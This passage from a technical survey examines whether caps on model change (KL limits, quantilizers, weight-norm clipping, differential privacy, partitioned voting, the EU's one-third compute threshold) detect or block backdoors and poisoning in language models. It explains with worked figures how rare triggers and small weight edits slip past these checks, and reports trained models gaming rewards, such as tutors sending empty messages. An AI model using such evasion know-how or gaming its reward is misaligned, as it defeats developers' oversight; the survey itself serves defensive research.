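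Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) report in *Embedding Safety into RL* that in practice the method tends to overshoot the permitted cost and oscillate around it. They redefined the distance between policies so that it becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set. An exact update from a safe policy could then never leave that set. But the exact update requires the true average costs, which a developer can only estimate.

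These guarantees cover expected reward or the expected value of specified costs. Suppose a developer gives each harmful reply a cost of 1,000 and permits an average cost of 1 per prompt. A backdoor that responds to one prompt in a million adds about 0.001 to the average, so a policy with this backdoor can fully satisfy the constraint.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the ratio of new to old probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the idea. The system starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top share q. Every action then satisfies

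new probability ≤ base probability ÷ q

When q is 0.1, the probability of an action that the base distribution produces once in a million tries can rise to at most one in 100,000. Expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, even for kinds of harm nobody specified, a bound that trust-region guarantees don't provide.

The expected benefit is less certain. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in a form whose simplest case is

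true average score ≥ measured average score − k ÷ q

where k is the average amount by which the measured score overstates the true one on actions from the base distribution. This assumes that the measured score never understates the true one. If it can understate it without limit, the guarantee disappears. In three simulated tasks, Carey's quantilizers achieved better true scores than agents trained to maximise a flawed score. In two of the tasks they did somewhat worse than plain imitation, and one of those was the only task that met the theorem's assumption. The quantilizers only approximated the ideal distribution, which may explain the gap.

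A cap on single actions also protects less when a harmful plan takes several steps. Suppose a plan has six steps and the base distribution takes each with probability 10%, so it completes the plan once in a million tries. A quantilizer with q at 0.1, applied separately at each step, could take every step with certainty. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Why a rare trigger hardly affects the average

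Let f be the share of prompts that contain the trigger. Then

average KL = f × (KL on triggered prompts) + (1 − f) × (KL on all other prompts)

If the model's outputs change only on the trigger, the second term is zero and the average is the trigger's frequency times the divergence on the trigger. Backdoored models can come close to this. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a trigger phrase made small models agree with a user's wrong suggestion almost every time, while their accuracy without the phrase stayed at about 88%. Accuracy is a coarser measure than KL divergence, so this doesn't show that the second term was exactly zero.

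Now take a trigger that appears in one prompt per million, and an update that raises the probability of a bad reply to it from one in a million to 99%:

KL on the trigger = 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.000001) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.999999) ≈ 13.67 − 0.05 ≈ 13.6 nats

average KL = 0.000001 × 13.6 = 0.0000136 nats

An average bound of 0.1 nats would allow about 7,300 such backdoors with separate triggers at once, or a single backdoor whose trigger appeared in one prompt in 136. If the old model would have given the bad reply only once in 10^50 tries, the divergence on the trigger rises to 114 nats, but the average is still only 0.000114 nats, far below the bound.

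A tighter bound would mostly catch an edit's side effects on ordinary behaviour, which an attacker can work to reduce. The lowest average divergence that Zeng and colleagues reported for their edited agents on ordinary inputs was about 0.002 nats, roughly 150 times the trigger's contribution in this example. A bound below 0.002 nats would have rejected those edits, but only because they slightly disturbed ordinary behaviour.

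Testing on a sample of prompts has a similar problem. The chance that 10,000 prompts include the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A 95% chance of sampling at least one prompt with the trigger would take about 3 million prompts. Even if one of the 10,000 contained the trigger, the sample average would be only 0.00136 nats, so a developer would have to look at the largest divergence in the sample instead of the mean. A secret string might never occur in ordinary prompts, in which case f is zero and the string adds nothing to the average.

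The result depends on which prompts the developer averages over. If an attacker poisons 10% of a fine-tuning dataset, the same backdoor adds about 1.36 nats to the dataset's average, and a limit of 0.1 nats would block it. A KL limit measured on the training data, against a clean reference, could therefore protect against poisoned fine-tuning but not against direct edits to the weights. It would also do little against pretraining attacks, where the poisoned share can be below one part in 100,000.

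### A worst-case cap, one update at a time

Suppose a developer could enforce a cap of 0.1 nats on every prompt, triggered or not, measured over the whole reply. If a bad reply has probability p before an update, the highest probability q that it can reach afterwards satisfies

q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln( (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p) ) = 0.1

This assumes that all other replies shrink in proportion, which is the cheapest way to make room for the bad one. Starting from one in a million, the solution is about 0.0119:

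0.0119 × ln(11,900) + 0.9881 × ln(0.9881) ≈ 0.112 − 0.012 = 0.100

A single update can therefore make the reply nearly 12,000 times more likely. Each later row of the table uses the previous row's answer as p in the equation. The table also shows a ratio cap, which lets an update at most double any probability.

| Updates | 0.1 nats from the previous version | At most double the previous version | 0.1 nats from the original | At most double the original |
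|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.0002% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.0004% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 24% | 0.0008% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 4 | 44% | 0.0016% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 66% | 0.0032% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 8 | over 99% | 0.026% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 20 | over 99% | over 99% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |

The doubling cap takes 20 updates because log₂(990,000) is 19.9. For common replies it looks looser than the KL cap, since it lets a probability rise from 50% to 100% in one update, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. For rare replies it is far stricter. If the bad reply started at a probability of one in 10^50, the doubling cap would need 167 updates to reach 99%, but the KL cap would need only eight. KL divergence weights the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability by the new probability, so raising an almost impossible reply to a probability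 of 0.1% adds very little divergence.

The direction of the divergence matters too. With the old-to-new version, which Schulman and colleagues use, a cap of 0.1 nats would let the probability of the harmful reply reach about 9.5% after the first update and 28% after the second. That version sets an even looser limit on a reply that the old model almost never gave.

A cap on each token instead of each reply can be even looser. Suppose the bad reply is 200 tokens long and the old model gives each token a probability of 93.3% given the ones before, so the whole reply has a probability of about one in a million. Making every token certain changes the outputs by 0.069 nats per token, which a cap of 0.1 nats per token would allow in a single update. In real replies, the first few tokens usually account for most of the improbability, but a per-token cap still permits a larger total change the longer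 the reply is.

Measuring every update against the original model stops the accumulation. However many updates follow, the probability of the bad reply stays at or below 1.2% under the KL cap and two in a million under the doubling cap. At those limits, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 70% chance of getting at least one bad reply under the KL cap and a 0.02% chance under the doubling cap.

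A backdoor can fit within an average bound even if the developer measures from the original model instead of the previous version. The backdoor in the earlier example adds only 0.0000136 nats in total, which is within the limit either way.

A cap measured from the original model also restricts useful learning. If the original model solves a maths problem half the time, a cap of 0.1 nats limits its success rate to at most 72%, however long training runs. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, the limit is 8% under the KL cap and 2% under the doubling cap. Developers who want more improvement have a reason to move the reference. Some training runs for reasoning models already do this through "reference resets", which replace the reference model partway through training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets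 worked better than using a smaller penalty from the start or reducing the penalty when progress stalled. After each reset, the model can move as far from its new starting point as it could from the old one.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted source

Even a fixed reference helps only as much as it can be trusted. The usual reference is a language model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model does not mean staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because the training data can't rule it out. A new policy that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

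Their main theorem extends this to new situations. It applies to an ideal imitator that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its data and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people will behave as usual until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the reward. Nothing in the data contradicts it. If the imitator gives this hypothesis a weight w, a policy that follows it diverges from the imitator by at most ln(1/w) nats in total, no matter how long it continues. For a weight of one in a million, the limit is 13.8 nats.

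The unprecedented event works much like a trigger, although nobody planted it. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The model played a teacher, and a separate program rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They built the limit into the model's architecture, so that divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens. The trained teachers learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which was a safe score. Once both sides were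 sending empty messages, the original Mixtral also predicted more of them, so most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns and almost none afterwards.

An older OpenAI model judged the original model's conversations better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teachers and 89% with the 20-nat ones. With a budget of 10 nats, training can make a model always do something that the original does only once in about 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the trained policy was probably further from real people than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silence was at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence rather than the average per token.

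The experiment supports the claim that a policy can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour with little KL divergence. It doesn't test the theorem's more alarming case, in which the simple behaviour is to seize control of the reward. The theorem also concerns an idealised learner that no one can build. Cohen and colleagues defend KL divergence against the alternatives. If a trusted reference gives an outcome zero probability, any policy with finite KL divergence from it does too. A limit on total variation, by contrast, lets the policy shift probability onto reward-maximising actions that the reference would never take.

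Their remedy is a more pessimistic reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true human policy is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy within a given KL budget of this reference is also within that budget of the human policy. No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation, and the frequent requests for help could make the method impractical at first.

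### When the reward has extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that rare behaviour can get around a limit on the average change in outputs, even without a trigger. The paper treats measured reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies have a very high average reward and almost zero KL divergence from the reference, yet are no more useful than the reference.

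The arithmetic is nearly the same as for a rare trigger. If a policy copies the reference except that it gives one unusual reply a fraction α of the time, and the reference gives that reply with a much smaller probability p, then

KL ≈ α × ln(α ÷ p)

Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises this probability to 10/t gains at least about 10 in average reward. For t = 1,000, the policy exceeds t in 1% of replies, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it exceeds t in one reply in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the reward instead had a light tail, with the reference exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats however large t was.

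Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out rarer and more extreme ones.

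They add the caveats that training might never find the low-divergence policies the theorem describes, and that a developer can prevent the problem by capping the reward. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, usefulness keeps growing as the penalty weakens. Independence probably fails in practice, which would explain why usefulness fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments even though the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason current training works as well as it does.

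### What these limits do prevent

Recent tests support a narrower use of KL limits. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to please a flawed AI judge, with KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. The model learned to exploit the judge to a similar degree at every weight, as measured by a stronger judge.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, had better results against emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned models on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, a KL penalty towards the original model largely prevented misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. The penalty also hindered learning from the narrow data and from a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. They cite another study in which the misbehaviour spread after only a little further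 training without the penalty.

The two results are consistent if the penalty's effect depends on how strongly training favours the bad behaviour. The flawed judge rewarded that behaviour directly, so the reward could offset the penalty. Nothing in the narrow data required misbehaviour elsewhere, so a modest penalty was probably enough to prevent it. Neither experiment involved a trigger.

Broad misbehaviour is also what an average bound detects best. If an update raises the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 20% on every prompt, the average divergence is 0.43 nats, over 30,000 times that of the backdoor with the one-in-a-million trigger. More generally,

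share of prompts with a KL of at least D ≤ average KL ÷ D

so an average of 0.001 nats guarantees that at most one prompt in 1,000 has changed by a full nat or more. Developers can rely on this for the prompts they average over, whatever caused the change.

Limits on each update also slow changes that have no consistent direction. Under the doubling cap, 20 updates that all favour the bad reply can raise its probability from one in a million to near certainty. If each update instead doubled or halved that probability at random, a change that large would typically take about 400 updates, and the reply would be as likely to become rarer as more common. This is the strongest argument for small steps when nobody is attacking, but a flawed reward can push ordinary training in the same direction every time.

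A cap on how far a new model's outputs may move from those of a fixed, trusted model on any prompt would also constrain triggered behaviour, if anyone could verify it. Sampling can't verify it when the trigger is rare, and no efficient test can detect a cryptographic backdoor. But a developer can enforce a cap while the system runs, without knowing whether the new model has a backdoor. Cohen and colleagues' architecture did this for KL divergence. A simpler method is to have the trusted model write ten replies and let the new model choose one. On any prompt, no reply can then be more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted model. However, the system can give only answers that the trusted model might have written. The cap also applies to each reply separately, so if an agent acts over six replies, a given sequence of them can be up to a million times as likely as it was under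 the trusted model.

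## Limits on weight movement and on each example's influence

A cap on how far the weights may move requires no test prompts, so it applies even when a trigger is too rare to appear in a sample of them. Most experience with such caps comes from federated learning, in which many parties train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current weights to some of the participants, often phones. Each participant trains on its own data and returns the resulting weight change, and the server adds the average of these changes to the shared model.

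Averaging dilutes the influence of a single attacker. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced a way around this called model replacement. If 30 participants take part in a round, the attacker works out the change that would plant a backdoor and sends it multiplied by 30. That makes the update unusually large, and norm clipping exploits this. The server chooses a cap M and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

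clipped update = update ÷ max(1, ‖update‖ ÷ M)

### Early results on clipping

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping, which caps the norm of each update, on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each training round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, knew the cap, and took part in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A cap of 5 did not stop it, but also adding a little random noise to the weights weakened the backdoor.

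Other results from the period were less favourable. The 2018 paper found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop its backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated Sun and colleagues' test on other data. Backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time with a cap of 10, and a backdoor in a model trained on tweets worked 43% of the time with a cap of 15.

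Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, then chose backdoor inputs that hardly any honest participant would have. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and favourable tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. During training, their attacker repeatedly pulled the weights back to within the permitted distance of the shared model, so clipping did not shrink its updates. The attacker took part in only one round in ten, but with a carefully tuned distance, the attack got past clipping and the four other defences they tried. Less frequent attacks also worked if training continued for long enough.

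The two studies are compatible. Clipping limits how much an attacker can change the model in one round, but whether the change lasts depends on the data honest participants train the model on afterwards. Sun and colleagues gave honest participants correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, which helped undo the damage. When Wang and colleagues did the same with their rare examples, their attack also weakened, although it was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of them. An attacker who uses a secret string as the trigger avoids this correction, because nobody else has examples of it.

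Stricter defences can exclude honest participants with unusual data. One defence, Krum, keeps only the update closest to the others. In a test by Wang and colleagues, it never chose an update from an honest participant whose data included the Southwest planes. In another test, it excluded both the attacker and an honest participant who had 588 correctly labelled photographs of a different airline's planes. The shared model then classified that airline's planes poorly.

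More recent work uses clipping mainly as a baseline that takes little computation. *SABRE-FL* (2025) sets the cap at the median of the participants' updates, and *DOPA* (2025) tests a new attack against defences that include caps of 1.0 and 0.1. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) calls clipping a partial defence and leaves testing it combined with other methods to future work.

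### Comparing implants with ordinary training

Clipping in federated learning relies on comparing one participant with many others. A developer who trains a model alone can see only the total movement, which would probably not have revealed the attack by Sun and colleagues, judging by their figures. If all participants have equal amounts of data, a cap of 5 lets one attacker among 30 move the shared model by 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17, per round, which was enough to implant the backdoor. If each honest update had a norm of 1.5, the norm of their average would range from about 0.27, with the updates pointing in unrelated directions, to 1.5, with all of them pointing the same way. A cap on total movement tight enough to stop the attack would therefore have stopped the training as well.

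Edits to language models raise the same difficulty. The edits described earlier had relative norm changes between 0.29% and 7.56% in a single matrix. The learning rate allows a rough comparison with ordinary training, because AdamW, a very common optimizer, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. Halder and colleagues pretrained a 1.3-billion-weight model at a learning rate of 0.000313. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, one step at that rate could produce a relative norm change of up to about 1.6%.

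Fine-tuning normally uses a lower learning rate. At 0.00002, each step changes the weights by at most 0.1%, so 100 steps add up to at most 10% if they all point the same way and about 1% if their directions are unrelated. The true figures are probably lower, because noisy gradients partly cancel in the optimizer. Even so, a cap of 0.29% per matrix would allow only about three full-sized steps in the same direction, or eight in unrelated ones. A cap on the whole model would be even less useful. If the model had 100 matrices of equal norm, a 0.29% edit to one would change the whole by only 0.029%.

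A cap could instead limit the spectral norm, which is the most a weight change can alter a matrix's output for an input of length 1. The earlier rank-one edit to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a total norm and a spectral norm of 0.41. A random change with the same total norm would have a spectral norm of about 0.013. A cap between these two spectral norms would block the edit but allow evenly spread changes. But real training updates aren't random, and low-rank adapters concentrate their changes by design, so the cap would probably restrict ordinary fine-tuning too. An attacker could also try to spread the edit over several layers.

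Wang and colleagues proved that a backdoor may require very little movement. Suppose someone can fool a model on each of n rare inputs by altering the input by at most r. Then, under certain conditions, there is a change to one layer's weights that makes the model give the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs, with

‖ΔW‖ ≤ r × √n ÷ ρ

Here each original weight matrix has a norm of at most 1, and ρ is larger when the activations for different inputs are easier to tell apart. With r = 0.1, n = 25 and ρ = 5, a change of 0.1 is enough. The layer's output stays exactly the same on every clean input in the set. The proof requires that the clean and rare inputs together don't outnumber the layer's activations, so it covers only a limited sample of the inputs the model might receive. Within that limit, a model that is easier to fool with small changes to its inputs would need a tighter cap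 on its weights.

### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

Developers can also restrict where the weights may move. One approach identifies the weights a model uses to refuse harmful requests and freezes them during fine-tuning. Another subtracts the part of each update that would interfere with chosen activations. For one protected activation vector p of length 1, the corrected update is

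ΔW' = ΔW − (ΔW p)pᵀ

Multiplying by p gives ΔW'p = 0, so the layer's output for p stays the same. The same calculation works for a set of perpendicular directions. Such constraints suit cases where harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakens refusals, because they act on the components that the fine-tuning would damage.

These defenses give much less protection against backdoors. If the update ΔW is a rank-one edit αuvᵀ and v is perpendicular to p, then ΔW p is already zero and the correction removes nothing. Wang and colleagues construct such an edit in their proof, and it has no effect on any of the chosen clean inputs. Zeng and colleagues hid commands in neurons that contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs, and a search for safety-relevant weights would probably overlook those neurons. Freezing the refusal weights makes it harder to plant a backdoor that switches off refusals, but an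 attacker may still be able to change the inputs to those weights or how later layers use their output.

Freezing many weights also limits useful learning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned models with 1 billion weights to choose the right software tool for a request. Accuracy was 67% when they trained adapters in every layer and 54% when they froze the first 13 layers and trained only the last three. They froze those layers to make the system faster. Protecting only a few selected weights would probably reduce accuracy less.

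### Why clean loss is a poor alarm

A developer who can't set a tight cap might instead watch for damage by measuring the loss on clean data, that is, how badly the model predicts it. Near a minimum of that loss, the gradient is close to zero. If training or an edit then moves the weights w by δ, the loss becomes

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The rise depends on the square of the movement, so moving a tenth as far in the same direction raises the loss by only a hundredth as much. Some directions have no curvature at all, such as the unused feature in the one-poison classifier.

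Halder and colleagues proved a related result for poisoned pretraining. If training reaches a well-defined minimum and the training loss depends smoothly on the poisoned share of the data, the weights move in proportion to that share and the clean loss rises with the square of the share. They measured a different power law in real pretraining runs on models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights. Its exponent was not a whole number and changed during training. It started near 1, then fell towards 0 in smaller models and rose in larger ones.

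The exponent relates damage to the poisoned share, not to the distance the weights moved, so it doesn't contradict the formula above. Halder and colleagues suggest that real models have many directions with almost no curvature, where a little poison can push the weights a long way. Longer training reaches more of these directions, so a run of limited length never settles at the minimum that the proof assumes. This is their hypothesis about language models, but they proved that a similar mechanism produces non-integer powers in a simpler model.

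Clean loss may still fail to reveal poisoning if it rises as a non-integer power of the poisoned share. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' smallest model made up 0.0035% of its training data. If replacing 1% of the data with poison raised clean perplexity by 5%, those documents would raise it by about 0.00006% with an exponent of 2 and about 0.001% with an exponent of 1.5. Ordinary variation between training runs would probably hide either increase. An exponent close to 0 would give a much larger increase, but Halder and colleagues warn that the power law may not extend to very small poisoned shares.

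### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, originally intended to stop models from revealing personal data, limits how much any single training example can influence the finished model. The usual training method clips the gradient from each example to a fixed norm and adds random noise before updating the weights. The guarantee against poisoned data holds whatever the trigger or payload, but it does not protect against an insider who edits the weights directly.

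Because of the noise, the same dataset can produce many different models, each with some probability. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use the standard definition. Training is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(model in S, trained on A) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, trained on B)

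A smaller ε means a stricter limit. To see what this implies for poisoning, let S be the set of models with a particular backdoor. Start with the clean dataset and introduce the poisoned examples one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of a backdoored model by at most e^ε, so two steps multiply it by at most e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). After k steps,

P(backdoor, with k poisoned examples) ≤ e^(kε) × P(backdoor, with clean data)

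The table applies this bound to the 250 documents from the pretraining experiments, treating each document as one example. The last column gives the smallest number of poisoned examples for which the bound no longer rules out turning a one-in-a-million outcome into a certainty.

| ε | Largest increase from 250 poisoned examples | Examples needed to go from one in a million to certainty |
|---|---|---|
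| 0.01 | 12-fold | at least 1,382 |
| 0.1 | 7 × 10^10-fold | at least 139 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^108-fold | at least 14 |
| 8 | 4 × 10^868-fold | at least 2 |

If ε is 0.01, a backdoor that clean training would produce once in a billion runs would still appear in fewer than one in 80 million. If ε is 1, the bound allows the backdoor to become 10^108 times as likely. That guarantees nothing, because no developer could show that the backdoor was rare enough under clean training to stay rare after such an increase.

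The same inequality applies to good outcomes. If 250 accurate documents are the only source on a rare disease, training with ε at 0.01 can make the model at most about 12 times as likely to learn their content as it would be without them. A limit strict enough to block a backdoor that depends on a few hundred examples therefore also blocks useful knowledge that depends on as few.

Practical methods usually provide a weaker guarantee, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Over k poisoned examples, the additions grow to

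δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

With ε at 0.01, δ at one in a million and 250 poisoned examples, the attacker could have up to about a 0.1% chance of success even if clean training never produced the backdoor.

In experiments, private training has often resisted poisoning better than the bound guarantees. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks achieved less than the theory allowed. *Amulet* (2025) reports a backdoor experiment on a language model with 3 billion weights. Training with ε at 1 suppressed the backdoor when few records were poisoned, and reduced accuracy by at most 7.6 percentage points from a baseline of 95.76%. With ε at 8, accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points. But with 3,367 poisoned records, the attack succeeded 98.6% and 97.3% of the time in the two privately trained models.

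*Amulet* also cites an analysis that attributes the protection to gradient clipping alone, at settings too loose to give any guarantee. Clipping each example's gradient may therefore be worthwhile in practice even when the formal bound is useless. However, *Amulet* also cites a study in which private models could be more vulnerable than ordinary ones.

Pretraining with differential privacy is possible at a modest scale. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained this way from start to finish. It was the largest open model trained like this at the time, but it was less capable than comparable models trained without differential privacy.

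### Separate models that vote

Another way to limit each example's influence is to let it affect only one of many models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes their most common answer as the prediction. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to its content, so adding a poisoned example can't change which part the others go to.

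Suppose 11 classifiers judge an email, and eight call it dangerous while three call it safe. In the worst case, each poisoned example corrupts a different classifier and reverses its vote. Two poisoned examples change the result from 8–3 to 6–5, and the answer stays the same. A third makes it 5–6. The answer therefore comes with a certificate against two added or removed examples. In general,

certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

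with a small correction for ties. The certificate can never exceed half the number of classifiers. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

Using more classifiers allows larger certificates but leaves each one less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi tested this trade-off on 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs. The third column gives the number of changes the vote could withstand on at least half of the test images while still classifying them correctly.

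| Data | Classifiers | Changes withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Photographs | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |

On the harder task, increasing the number of classifiers from 50 to 250 weakened the guarantee because the individual classifiers became so inaccurate. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, no other method can improve on voting's guarantee by more than a constant factor, provided that the individual models are as data-efficient as possible.

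Voting can also protect against triggers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the only requirement is that the trigger would not fool the models if their training data were clean. But each certificate applies to a single input, so a large margin on an ordinary prompt doesn't guarantee one on the same prompt with a trigger. The system would have to count the votes on every input as it arrived and decline to act when the margin was too small.

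### Certificates for language models

Text is harder to certify because every token affects the ones that follow. Ghitu and Wicker had all their models vote on each token before generating the next. They certified that an answer would stay exactly the same. They also certified that a particular harmful answer would not appear, which is easier to guarantee.

For the tool-choosing task, 50,000 fine-tuning examples were divided among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. This is more than the 50 to 90 examples that were enough for several simple fine-tuning backdoors, but fewer than the 750 that SilentCall required. On one graphics card, the 500 models took 150 seconds to answer, while one model took 0.3 seconds. Running them in parallel would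 remove most of the delay but not the extra computation. Freezing the first 13 layers made the system about six times faster but lowered the median guaranteed minimum from 249 changed examples to 163.

The guarantees were much weaker for models trained on human preferences. With 20 models, the best voting method guaranteed that an average of about eight tokens would stay the same after one change to the data. After nine changes, the average fell to about one token. Guarantees against a specific harmful reply covered 20 to 25 tokens after one change and 8 to 9 after nine.

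Voting worked far better against an actual attack than these certificates guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models insert a chosen subject, such as Tesla, into their replies. In the most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. The certificates are calculated as if one poisoned example gave the attacker full control of a model, but real attacks usually need many examples in each part of the data.

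These guarantees cover only the data used in fine-tuning or preference training. The voting models start as copies of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could influence every vote. To certify answers against 250 poisoned pretraining documents, a developer would have to pretrain more than 500 models on separate data. If they split the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the Souly experiments, each would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 26 million weights instead of 13 billion.

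## Review thresholds, and checks that work on small changes

Most developers don't have the resources to train hundreds of separate models, or to search thoroughly for backdoors after every update, so they need a rule for which changes get a new review. The obvious criterion is the size of the change. The European Union already has a size rule for modified models, though for a different purpose.

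### The one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Other companies often fine-tune the model before using it, and the Act doesn't specify when one of them becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025) filled this gap in its guidelines. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if

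training compute for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other.

The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model significantly, including in risks that the original provider could not have foreseen. It made the threshold relative because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. Few modifications currently reach the threshold, as the Commission intended. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning should not trigger providers' obligations, and a company whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only that modification, not the whole model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.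 Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The threshold therefore divides responsibility between companies. Nobody designed it to detect tampering, and an implant comes nowhere near it. A standard estimate of training compute is

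operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For the largest model in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, this gives

whole training run: 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22

250 poisoned documents: 6 × 13 billion × 420,000 ≈ 3 × 10^16

The poisoned documents made up about 1.6 millionths of the training run, roughly 200,000 times less than the one-third threshold. A modifier would have to train this model on about 87 billion tokens to reach that threshold. Lowering it to 420,000 tokens would cover almost every fine-tuning run but still miss direct edits, which use no training compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same point about removing a model's safeguards. It cites a 2024 experiment that removed them with ten training examples for less than $0.20, and concludes that the most dangerous modifications fall below any such threshold.

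The one-third rule also doesn't apply to the company that made the model. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, any change the original provider later makes counts as part of the same model's life, never as a new model. Providers of models with systemic risk must still keep assessing and reducing that risk, but the rule doesn't set when they must review a model again.

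Other proposals sort modifications by type or effect. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal that counts reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking as substantial modifications, and system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Training on a few dozen poisoned examples could easily pass as minor fine-tuning. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* considers measuring the change in behaviour by comparing capability profiles or individual answers. This is closer to what a safety reviewer needs, but even comparing answers would reveal a backdoor only if the test questions happened to include the trigger.

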